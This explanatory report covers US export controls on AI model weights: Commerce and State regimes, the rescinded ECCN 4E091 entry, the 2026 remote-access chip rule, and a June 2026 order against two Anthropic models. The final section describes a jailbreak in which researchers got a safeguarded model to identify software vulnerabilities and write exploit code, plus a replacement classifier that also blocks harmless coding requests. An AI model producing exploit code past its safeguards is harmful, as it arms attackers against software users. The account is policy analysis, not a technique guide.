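# Moving AI Model Weights from Commerce Export Controls to the US Munitions List

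## Model weights and the two US export-control lists

The United States controls exports of sensitive goods, software and know-how through two sets of regulations. The Department of Commerce administers the rules for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications, and the Department of State administers the rules for military items. When the government has restricted artificial intelligence (AI) models, it has used the Commerce system. If it instead regulated the file that holds a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) as a weapon, the effects would depend on what that file is and how each system treats the items on its list.

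### Weights, access and publication

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers called model weights. During training, a developer's computers adjust billions or trillions of these weights until the model performs well. A fairly short program then uses the final weights to compute a response to whatever a user types. Because the weights determine the model's behavior, anyone who has them and enough computing hardware can run the model. One trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket drive.

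Most customers never receive the weights. They use the model through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send prompts to the developer's servers and get responses back. The weights stay on those servers, and the developer can screen requests, keep logs and close accounts. It has none of these controls over someone who has a copy of the weights. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, an adversary with the weights could run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competing system. The article adds that a foreign adversary may not need the weights if a prompt to the public service draws out the information it wants.

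Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights and sell access, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterwards. Export law treats published material leniently, but Commerce and State apply different tests. As Just Security explains, Commerce excludes information that is publicly available without restrictions on its further dissemination, which covers an ordinary public website. State's exclusion for the "public domain" depends on particular channels, such as bookstores, public libraries and university research that is normally published. Some information passes the Commerce test but fails the State one. Open weights might be an example, though this is an inference from the general tests, not a ruling on weights.

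### Two statutes, two agencies

Modern US export controls date from 1940, when Congress authorized the President to restrict exports of military equipment and munitions. Congress extended the power to civilian goods in 1942, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The civilian controls have had a less stable legal basis than the military ones. Their main statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force under a declared national emergency until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which has no expiration date. ECRA is the legal basis for the principal powers of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*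 (2026).

The Arms Export Control Act (AECA) governs military exports. The President has delegated the Act's export powers to the Secretary of State, whose Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). In fiscal year 2025, the State Department authorized $226.8 billion of privately contracted arms exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026).

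| | Commerce system | State system |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | ECRA | AECA |
| Regulations | EAR | ITAR |
| Agency | BIS | DDTC |
| List | Commerce Control List; each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) | US Munitions List (USML) |
| Purpose | Control of dual-use items, and of some less sensitive military ones | Control of defense articles, the technical data behind them, and defense services |
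| A listed item | License requirement varies with the item, destination, recipient and use | License needed for nearly any foreign destination, unless an exemption applies |
| An unlisted item | Still subject to the EAR, under the label "EAR99"; usually needs no license | Not a defense article; normally falls to Commerce |

Commerce has broad jurisdiction but requires licenses selectively. An ordinary item that is not on the Commerce Control List is still subject to the EAR, but an exporter needs a license for it only in special cases, such as an embargoed destination, a barred recipient or a prohibited use. Unpublished weights most likely fall into this residual category today, though this too is an inference from the general rule. The ITAR, by contrast, cover only the items and technical data that State designates on the USML, according to the definition of a defense article reproduced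 by CustomsMobile, a site that republishes trade regulations. Letting any foreigner have a designated item or designated data normally requires a license.

Commerce licenses some defense articles as well as dual-use goods, so the two lists don't divide neatly into civilian and military. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) describes reworking the lists as the focus of the Obama administration's export-control reform. Much of the overlap comes from that administration, which moved many less sensitive military parts to Commerce.

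### What counts as an export

Suppose that a developer in San Francisco holds weights that appear on one of the two lists.

A *license* is the government's permission for a particular transfer. If the developer wants to install a copy of the weights at a customer's data center in Seoul, it applies to BIS or DDTC, depending on which list covers the weights. DDTC can approve an application, approve it with conditions, return it for correction, or deny it.

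An *export*, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, includes any actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, "in any manner". The developer exports the weights if it copies them, unencrypted, to its own server in Dublin, even if no one in Ireland ever opens the file. (Both systems make an exception for some securely encrypted transfers.)

The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a *reexport* as a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the Dublin office later sends its copy to Dubai, US rules still apply, even though the copy is not sent from the United States.

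An individual is a *foreign person* if they are not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or a protected person such as a refugee or asylee. The EAR and the ITAR share this definition, according to a 2024 explainer on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' notes. An Indian researcher on a temporary work visa is therefore a foreign person, while one with a green card is not.

A *deemed export* is a release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. Under CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15*, a release can happen without a file transfer, through a conversation or a look at an item that reveals the technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* lists universities, high-technology research institutions and the computer sector among the typical users of deemed export licenses, so the kind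 of employer that trains AI models is familiar with the idea.

The two systems differ in how they determine which country an export goes to when the recipient is a foreign person. BIS looks only at the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. According to the ITAR text on CustomsMobile, DDTC counts every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, and any where the person holds permanent residency. Suppose an engineer was born a Chinese citizen, later became a Canadian one, and now works in San Francisco on a visa. Showing this engineer controlled technology under the EAR is an export to Canada, while showing the engineer technical data under the ITAR is an export to both Canada and China, which is under a US arms embargo. For a developer with many foreign-born staff, this may be the most immediate practical difference between the systems.

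Commerce's deemed-export rule has a gap that could matter for weights. It covers "technology" and source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not object code, the form that a machine executes, and weights do not clearly fit any of these categories. State's rule, published on eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, requires a license for oral, visual or documentary disclosure of technical data to foreign persons, however the data travel. eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* excludes a transfer of technical data to a US person from someone in the United States, so the developer could show listed weights to a citizen in Chicago without an export license.

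### Whether API use is an export

These definitions work well for a file but are hard to apply to a service. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether, when a foreign customer calls a model over an API, the export would be the weights, the computation that produces an answer, or the capability itself.

In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. It also said that a company does not export software by hosting it on a US server and letting foreigners use it remotely, as long as they cannot download it and do not receive any code, license key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) sets out this history and concludes that the rule BIS issued in November 2026 narrows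 the carve-out without entirely overturning it. By BIS's reasoning, ordinary API use does not export the weights. But its opinions interpret the EAR and do not bind the State Department. Under the ITAR, performing a defense service for a foreign person is itself an export, whether it happens in the United States or abroad. A defense service is, roughly, help given to a foreign person in designing, making or using a defense article. If the weights were a defense article, a developer could not assume that letting foreigners use them remotely was legally safe.

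The text a model produces is a separate problem, and the ITAR may already apply to it. Whether information is technical data depends on its content, so a missile-guidance schematic is just as sensitive when a model wrote it. The Law Reform Institute tested publicly available models from four leading US developers, with help from an expert who had done this kind of analysis for DDTC. According to Just Security, every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one USML category. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to defeat safeguards. They did not build anything to check the answers, and the judgment that the material was controlled was theirs, not the government's. The test therefore shows that the problem exists but gives little indication of its size.

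If such an answer reaches a user in China, it has been exported. The article argues that the exporter is the company that developed and deployed the closed-weight model, and that the user is only the recipient, because the EAR place responsibility on the person with authority to determine and control what leaves the country. Neither DDTC nor BIS had issued authoritative guidance on this question when the article appeared. An answer can be technical data even if the weights that produced it are not on any munitions list.

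### One system or the other

Before applying for anything, an exporter has to confirm whether ITAR or the EAR governs an item and then find the item's place on the relevant list, according to the Congressional Research Service. An exporter that cannot tell which system applies can file a commodity jurisdiction request, and DDTC will decide. Each item falls under only one of the two systems, so "reclassifying" model weights as munitions would move them from Commerce's jurisdiction to State's. It would not in itself make them classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret.

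Items have changed jurisdiction before, and the two best-known cases, which people often confuse, went in opposite directions. Congress moved commercial satellites onto the munitions list in 1999, which is the precedent for the move in this hypothetical. Most commercial encryption moved from the munitions list to Commerce in 1996, which is a precedent for later returning weights to Commerce. The copy of the January 2025 rule in ETO AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* still lists Executive Order 13026, which made the encryption transfer, among the legal authorities for the EAR.

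As of early December 2026, Commerce's export-control list has no entry for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created one, ECCN 4E091, for certain closed-weight models in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The entry never took practical effect, and BIS removed it on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No entry on the US Munitions List names the weights of general-purpose models, and no agency is known to have proposed one. Instead, in June 2026 the government ordered a single company, Anthropic, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its Claude models.

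A search of the federal record for controls on model weights now has to use both an old and a new term for AI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the new term has the existing statutory definition of AI and does not change earlier statutes or regulations, although the order also asks the President's science adviser to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. BIS's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), refers to "advanced SI semiconductors" and explains the substitution in a footnote, but still calls the regulation it rescinds the "AI Diffusion Rule". Other agencies are less consistent. Giella's *Trump's superintelligence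 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) reports that a single State Department web page used both terms.

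## ECCN 4E091: the Commerce control on model weights and its removal

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 dealt mainly with chips, limiting how much advanced computing hardware buyers in most countries could obtain. For model weights, it added one entry to the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, and a few supporting provisions. To write that entry, BIS had to define "the weights of frontier models" in terms an exporter could apply, and the drafters of a munitions listing would have to do the same.

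### The definition

In the Federal Register text of January 15, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security controlled the "parameters" of any AI model whose training took 10^26 or more "operations". Parameters, or weights, are all the values that a model learns in training. Operations are the arithmetic steps in the main training run and in any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not those in collecting and sorting the data.

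The first digit of an ECCN gives the category (4 is computers), and the letter gives the kind of item (D is software and E is technology). By choosing E, BIS classified these weights as technology rather than software, which put them clearly within the deemed-export rule.

### Counting the operations

Developers usually estimate training operations with the formula 6ND, which BIS derived in a technical note to the entry. A network layer with I inputs and O outputs, in which every input connects to every output, has N = I × O weights. Passing one piece of data through the layer takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Working backward to find how each weight should change takes twice as many, 4N. Training on one piece of data therefore takes 6N operations, and training on D pieces takes 6ND. For a language model, D is the number of training tokens (words or parts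 of words).

A dense model uses all of its weights on every token. Training one with 1 trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the entry would have covered the model. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^25 operations, so the entry would not have covered it. A model of this size reaches the entry's threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

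| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Operations | At or above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1 trillion weights | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Dense, 1 trillion weights | 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| Dense, 400 billion weights | 400 billion | 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Dense, 400 billion weights | 400 billion | 45 trillion | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes |
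| Mixture of experts, 1 trillion weights | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | No |

A mixture-of-experts model routes each token through a small part of its network. The one in the table has as many weights as the largest dense model and an equally large file, but its training compute is only about one-seventeenth of the threshold.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) anticipated one way around the count of training operations. A developer could use a lot of computation to train one model, have it write training data, and then train a second model on that data with much less computation. Under BIS's technical notes, if more than ten percent of the second model's training operations used unpublished data from a single generating model, the developer had to add the operations used to write that data to the second model's count. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished,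 the developer had to add the operations used to train that model too.

Suppose that 3 trillion of the 15-trillion-token model's training tokens were generated by an unpublished dense model with 400 billion weights, itself trained on 20 trillion tokens. Training the 15-trillion-token model takes 9 × 10^25 operations, training the generator adds 4.8 × 10^25, and generating the data adds roughly 2.4 × 10^24. The total is about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the model is no longer below the control's threshold of 10^26.

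These figures come from the developer's records. Someone who has only the file can count the weights but cannot determine how many tokens were used in training or where they came from.

### Published models

The entry did not cover published weights. In January 2025, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now". As beneficiaries, it mentioned small research groups that study model safety and small companies that build translation tools on open models.

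A developer could also train published weights further and keep the result private without losing the exclusion, provided the additional training stayed within 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25 percent of a reference amount of training if that was higher. (BIS's preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the regulatory text gives 2.5 × 10^25.) For a dense model with 1 trillion weights, 2.5 × 10^25 operations would allow training on about 4.2 trillion more tokens, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

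Another exclusion tied the threshold for closed models to the most capable open model, as judged by an aggregate of common benchmarks. The threshold was the estimated number of operations a developer would need to match that model using the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt from the control, even if its training had passed 10^26. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, the trillion-weight model trained on 20 trillion tokens would have needed no license. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model weaker than one they could download. The threshold was not to fall as algorithms improved, so developers would not lose an exclusion they already had.

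A developer could apply the test itself, relying on any BIS guidance or any technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS for a ruling. The text set no condition on the nationality of the open model's publisher, so a Chinese laboratory could have raised the American threshold by releasing a strong enough model.

### Licenses, allies and security conditions

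The entry required a license to send covered weights to any foreign country, including Canada. The Bureau of Industry and Security made an exception, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, for companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Such a company could receive weights without a license at a suitably secure facility anywhere except Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

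Everyone else faced a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS would refuse an application unless the applicant could justify approval. The preamble is inconsistent about the scope of this presumption, because BIS applies it to every application in one passage and promises a presumption of approval for the listed allies in another. The regulatory text applies the presumption of denial only to end users whose headquarters or ultimate parent is outside the listed places.

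So the developer in San Francisco could have copied its weights to its own server in Dublin, or to a Korean company's data center in Seoul, without a license. It could even have kept them in its own data center in Dubai. But it would have needed a license to give the same file to an Emirati company, and BIS expected to refuse that license. The Emirati company would still have needed the license if it received the file in Dublin, because its headquarters would still have been in the Emirates.

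The exception came with security conditions, which BIS postponed until January 15, 2026. The operator had to store the weights on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data and cap the output rate of every interface to them. An interface fast enough to leak the whole file within six months could give access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API. For a two-terabyte file, that threshold is about 130 kilobytes per second, slower than an ordinary home internet connection. The operator also had to vet anyone with unescorted access to the data center and exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country.

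### Foreign employees

The control covered deemed exports. Its text exempted only the "permanent regular employees" of companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States or one of the listed places. That exemption would have been unnecessary if the control had not applied to showing weights to a foreign employee.

The exemption would have removed most of the problem for the large US developers. An Indian or Chinese researcher with a permanent job at the San Francisco company could have worked with the weights without a license, because the exemption depended on the employer and the type of job, not on nationality. However, it lifted only the main license requirement. BIS also controlled the entry on anti-terrorism grounds for Iran, Syria and North Korea, and the exemption did not mention that control. It also did not cover a visiting academic, or an engineer in the San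 Francisco branch office of a company headquartered in Singapore.

### Training abroad, and training for someone else

The United States can claim jurisdiction over some foreign-made goods because they were made with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through "foreign direct product" rules, and it wrote one for model weights. If a developer outside the United States trained a model above the threshold on advanced chips subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the weights became subject to the EAR as well. BIS had found that many foreign developers used chips made directly with US technology.

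A French laboratory that trained such a model near Paris would have needed a US license to sell the weights to a Brazilian bank, even though neither company was American and the weights had never been in the United States. Fine-tuning or compressing the model later on different hardware would not have removed this requirement. The laboratory could have used the allied exception to sell the weights to a German company.

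Cloud companies posed a different problem. A US provider that rents out a cluster for a training run hands the finished weights to the customer. If the customer is the American subsidiary of a foreign company, this transfer happens inside the United States, but the subsidiary can then send the weights to its parent. BIS responded by adding a "red flag" to the list of warning signs it publishes for exporters. It said that a provider training a covered model for a company with headquarters or a parent outside the listed places should ask whether the customer intended to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to apply. A provider that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding and abetting a violation.

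BIS also used the entry in its chip provisions. Data-center operators with a special authorization to buy large numbers of chips needed further permission to use them to train a 4E091 model outside the listed places or for a company based outside them. BIS placed no new restrictions on access to finished models through applications and APIs, which it saw as the way for the rest of the world to benefit from these models without having their weights.

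### BIS's reasons, and the objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security's first argument for the control was the risk of misuse. It cited a 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support offensive cyber operations and assist mass surveillance. Developers build safeguards against such uses, but someone who has the weights can remove those safeguards more easily.

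BIS chose to control the weights because the other parts of a model are hard to keep secret. Developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, and competitors can reverse engineer much of the rest. These parts are of little use without the weights, and nobody can produce new weights for a frontier model without thousands of advanced chips. The rule therefore controlled both chips and weights, to make it harder for an adversary to train a model or obtain an existing one. BIS also stressed that a single leak could be permanent, since anyone with the file can copy it and send it around the world.

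The threshold has a weaker justification. BIS called computing effort a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. It cited evidence that performance improves with more computing when the architecture stays the same. But developers change their architectures, and a sparse model may be far more capable than a dense model trained with the same number of operations. BIS picked 10^26 operations because weaker models were already stored worldwide and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would have achieved little. It also observed that leading developers increase their computing power severalfold each year. Without regular revision, a threshold that marked the next generation of models in early 2025 would soon have covered much ordinary closed-weight work, unless open models had kept pace.

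Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and from US partners and allies over the impact of the rule as a whole. The list of favored places helps explain the allies' objections, since it included only ten of the European Union's 27 members and left out Poland, Israel, Switzerland and Singapore. The rule put countries like these in a middle tier for chips, with quotas and a route to larger purchases. It had no middle tier for weights, so the regulatory text gave a Polish company the same presumption of denial as a Chinese one.

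Critics had little chance to change the rule before BIS issued it. ECRA exempts export rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments first, so BIS used an "interim final rule", which takes legal effect while the agency is still collecting comments.

### From non-enforcement to removal

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and its general compliance date was May 15, 2025, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. BIS also set May 15 as the deadline for comments. In May, just before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

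The announcement did not amend the regulation, so 4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months. During that time, the text still contained a worldwide license requirement that BIS had promised not to apply. Some parts of the rule had codified earlier BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster notes that it was unclear whether those parts still held.

BIS's plans for the replacement shifted. In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS intended to rescind only "portions" of the rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). On February 26, 2026, the White House office that reviews regulations announced that it had received a final rule from BIS titled "AI Action Plan Implementation". The rule BIS issued in November had a different title and was again an interim final rule, so it may have been a separate project.

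Although the rule amends Commerce's regulations, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and is open for comment until January 19, 2027. In it, the Bureau formally rescinded the regulations that had implemented the AI Diffusion Rule and confirmed that it had never enforced them.

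### What the November 2026 rule controls

BIS now controls chips and access to them. It already required a license to export advanced AI chips to some countries, and it now also requires one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Sales to US-headquartered companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. BIS also narrowed the ways chip factories and packaging companies can show that a customer's chip falls outside the strictest controls.

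The larger change concerns remote access. A Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips might instead rent them in a Malaysian data center. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. If a data center takes on such customers only after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs the license. Data centers that already had such customers had 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what online shops and social networks show their users.

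According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), whether in one data center or across several linked ones. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A cluster reaches the limit with 2,500 chips rated at 4,800 TPP, one of the levels at which the strictest chip controls begin. At 16 bits, the limit equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. A cluster of that size would need more than four years at peak speed to perform 10^26 operations, and real training runs fall well short of peak speed. The new control therefore applies to clusters much smaller than a developer would want for training the kind of model 4E091 covered. It can also restrict a company that only wants to run a large model for many users.

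Under 4E091, BIS would have tried to stop a Chinese company from receiving the weights of an American model. The remote-access rule instead makes it harder for that company to use American chips abroad to train its own model or run one it has already obtained. It does not require a license to transfer weights.

No control specific to weights appears to survive. Morrison Foerster lists two parts of the old rule that BIS kept, and neither concerns weights: an exception for chip supply chains and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. The foreign direct product rule for weights and the red flag for cloud providers both depended on 4E091 for their scope, so neither could have any effect without it. Training on American-designed chips no longer by itself makes the French laboratory's weights subject to US rules.

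With the entry removed, unpublished weights in the United States most likely fall back into the EAR99 category. Commerce can still impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in June 2026. But the regulations no longer specify whether weights are "technology", and whether the deemed-export rule applies to them depends on that.

### China's draft control

China was reportedly considering a threshold for model weights while the United States was removing its own. Announcement No. 48, an October 2026 draft from China's Ministry of Commerce, would reportedly restrict exports of model weights based on training compute or parameter count, among other tests. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that the ministry also plans to add 40 products, in fields including AI and biotechnology, to a list of goods that exporters must register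 before sending them abroad. That may be a separate measure, and it would require registration rather than the license required under 4E091.

Unlike the American test, a parameter test would let a customs officer or outside expert check a model from its file alone, without the developer's training records. It would also treat a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion weights like a dense model of the same size, whereas the American count put them a factor of 20 apart. But a dense model with 100 billion weights could fall below a parameter threshold set for larger models and still exceed 10^26 operations if its developer trained it on about 170 trillion tokens. A rule that applied when a model exceeded either threshold would cover both the large mixture-of-experts model and the smaller dense one. If China also restricted the publication of weights, its control would go further than 4E091,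 which left developers free to publish them.

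## The June 2026 export-control order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026, ECCN 4E091 remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, but BIS was still declining to enforce it. That month, the Commerce Department instead restricted two AI models through a private letter to their developer, Anthropic.

BIS uses an *is-informed letter* to tell one company that it needs a license for particular items. The requirement takes effect immediately, and BIS does not publish it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular parties in China, often before issuing a broader public rule. The letter to Anthropic was broader than these earlier letters, covering nearly everyone outside the United States and many people inside it.

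### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests. A good enough "jailbreak", a technique for getting past such safeguards, could give any Fable 5 user some of the abilities Anthropic had reserved for its Mythos 5 partners.

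Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. It required an individual license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes. The requirement also covered deemed exports, so Anthropic needed a license to release the models to its own foreign employees in San Francisco. If using a model counts as exporting it, the words "any destination worldwide", read literally, would also have covered an American customer logging in from Paris.

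Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. Within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had been evaluating the models, was among the users who lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### Two accounts of the danger

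Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. The concern arose from a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly gave the administration's side, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes. By his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls as a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week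 government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily.

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had seen only minor, previously known vulnerabilities. After two weeks of testing, it reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own small models.

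That comparison is the most specific evidence either side has published, and it supports Anthropic's claim that this jailbreak gave an attacker little new. It can't show that the next jailbreak would be equally harmless. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find "universal" jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once, and the government may have been worried about those. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions another possible motive, a fear that a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the exploit, but this rests on anonymous sources.

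Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision at a House budget hearing that S&P Global (2026) reported on July 17. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told members who asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if Commerce worried less about how often a jailbreak would succeed than about the damage one success could do.

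Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year, the Department of War had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. This made the choice of target look suspicious, though it does not prove retaliation. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026).

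### How the restriction ended

Lutnick partly lifted the requirement in a second letter, dated June 26. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove says more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were approved.

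The second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. On paper, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could now work with Mythos 5, but the company still needed a license to let that engineer use Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards.

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. In the third letter, he cited several promises by Anthropic. The company would look for security risks and report any it found, cooperate with officials on how it releases its models, including later ones, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1.

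Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to recognize the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test the model and its safeguards before a broad release. It promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. No regulation requires any of this. Anthropic describes part of it as a continuation of nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so the letter did not prompt all of it.

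### Whether a model is "technology"

Lutnick cited two legal grounds in the June 12 letter, which Bloomberg published four days later. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS inform a person that specific exports of an item need a license because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a "military-intelligence" user or use.

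Neither ground required an entry on the Commerce Control List. Section 744.22(b) applies to any item subject to the EAR, including unlisted items in the EAR99 category. Commerce therefore did not need to rely on 4E091. It still had to show that the models were the kind of item the EAR cover and, for section 4817, that they were technology.

In the EAR, "technology" means information required for the development, production or use of another item, such as a commodity or software. ECRA has a similar definition, with "necessary" in place of "required". The drawings for a turbine blade are technology because a manufacturer needs them to make the blade. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Lutnick never identified the items for which Fable and Mythos were necessary. The firm also distinguishes a model from its weights. BIS had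 treated weights as technology in the AI Diffusion Rule but had not addressed whether a whole model was technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and did not refer to AI.

Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might have meant to control, and the legal case is different for each.

The weights fit best because they are the information anyone would need to run the model, and letting an employee work with them directly is probably a release of technology. But Anthropic's customers never receive them, so controlling the weights would affect only the company's foreign staff. Rozenshtein warns that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

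The model's answers are a plausible second candidate. If Fable explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation could itself be technology, because it could be information necessary for developing the tool. On this theory, however, the license requirement would depend on the content of each answer, and a recipe or a contract summary would not need a license. To justify blocking every answer, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous ones, a point on which the two sides disagreed. Lutnick also required a license for the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs.

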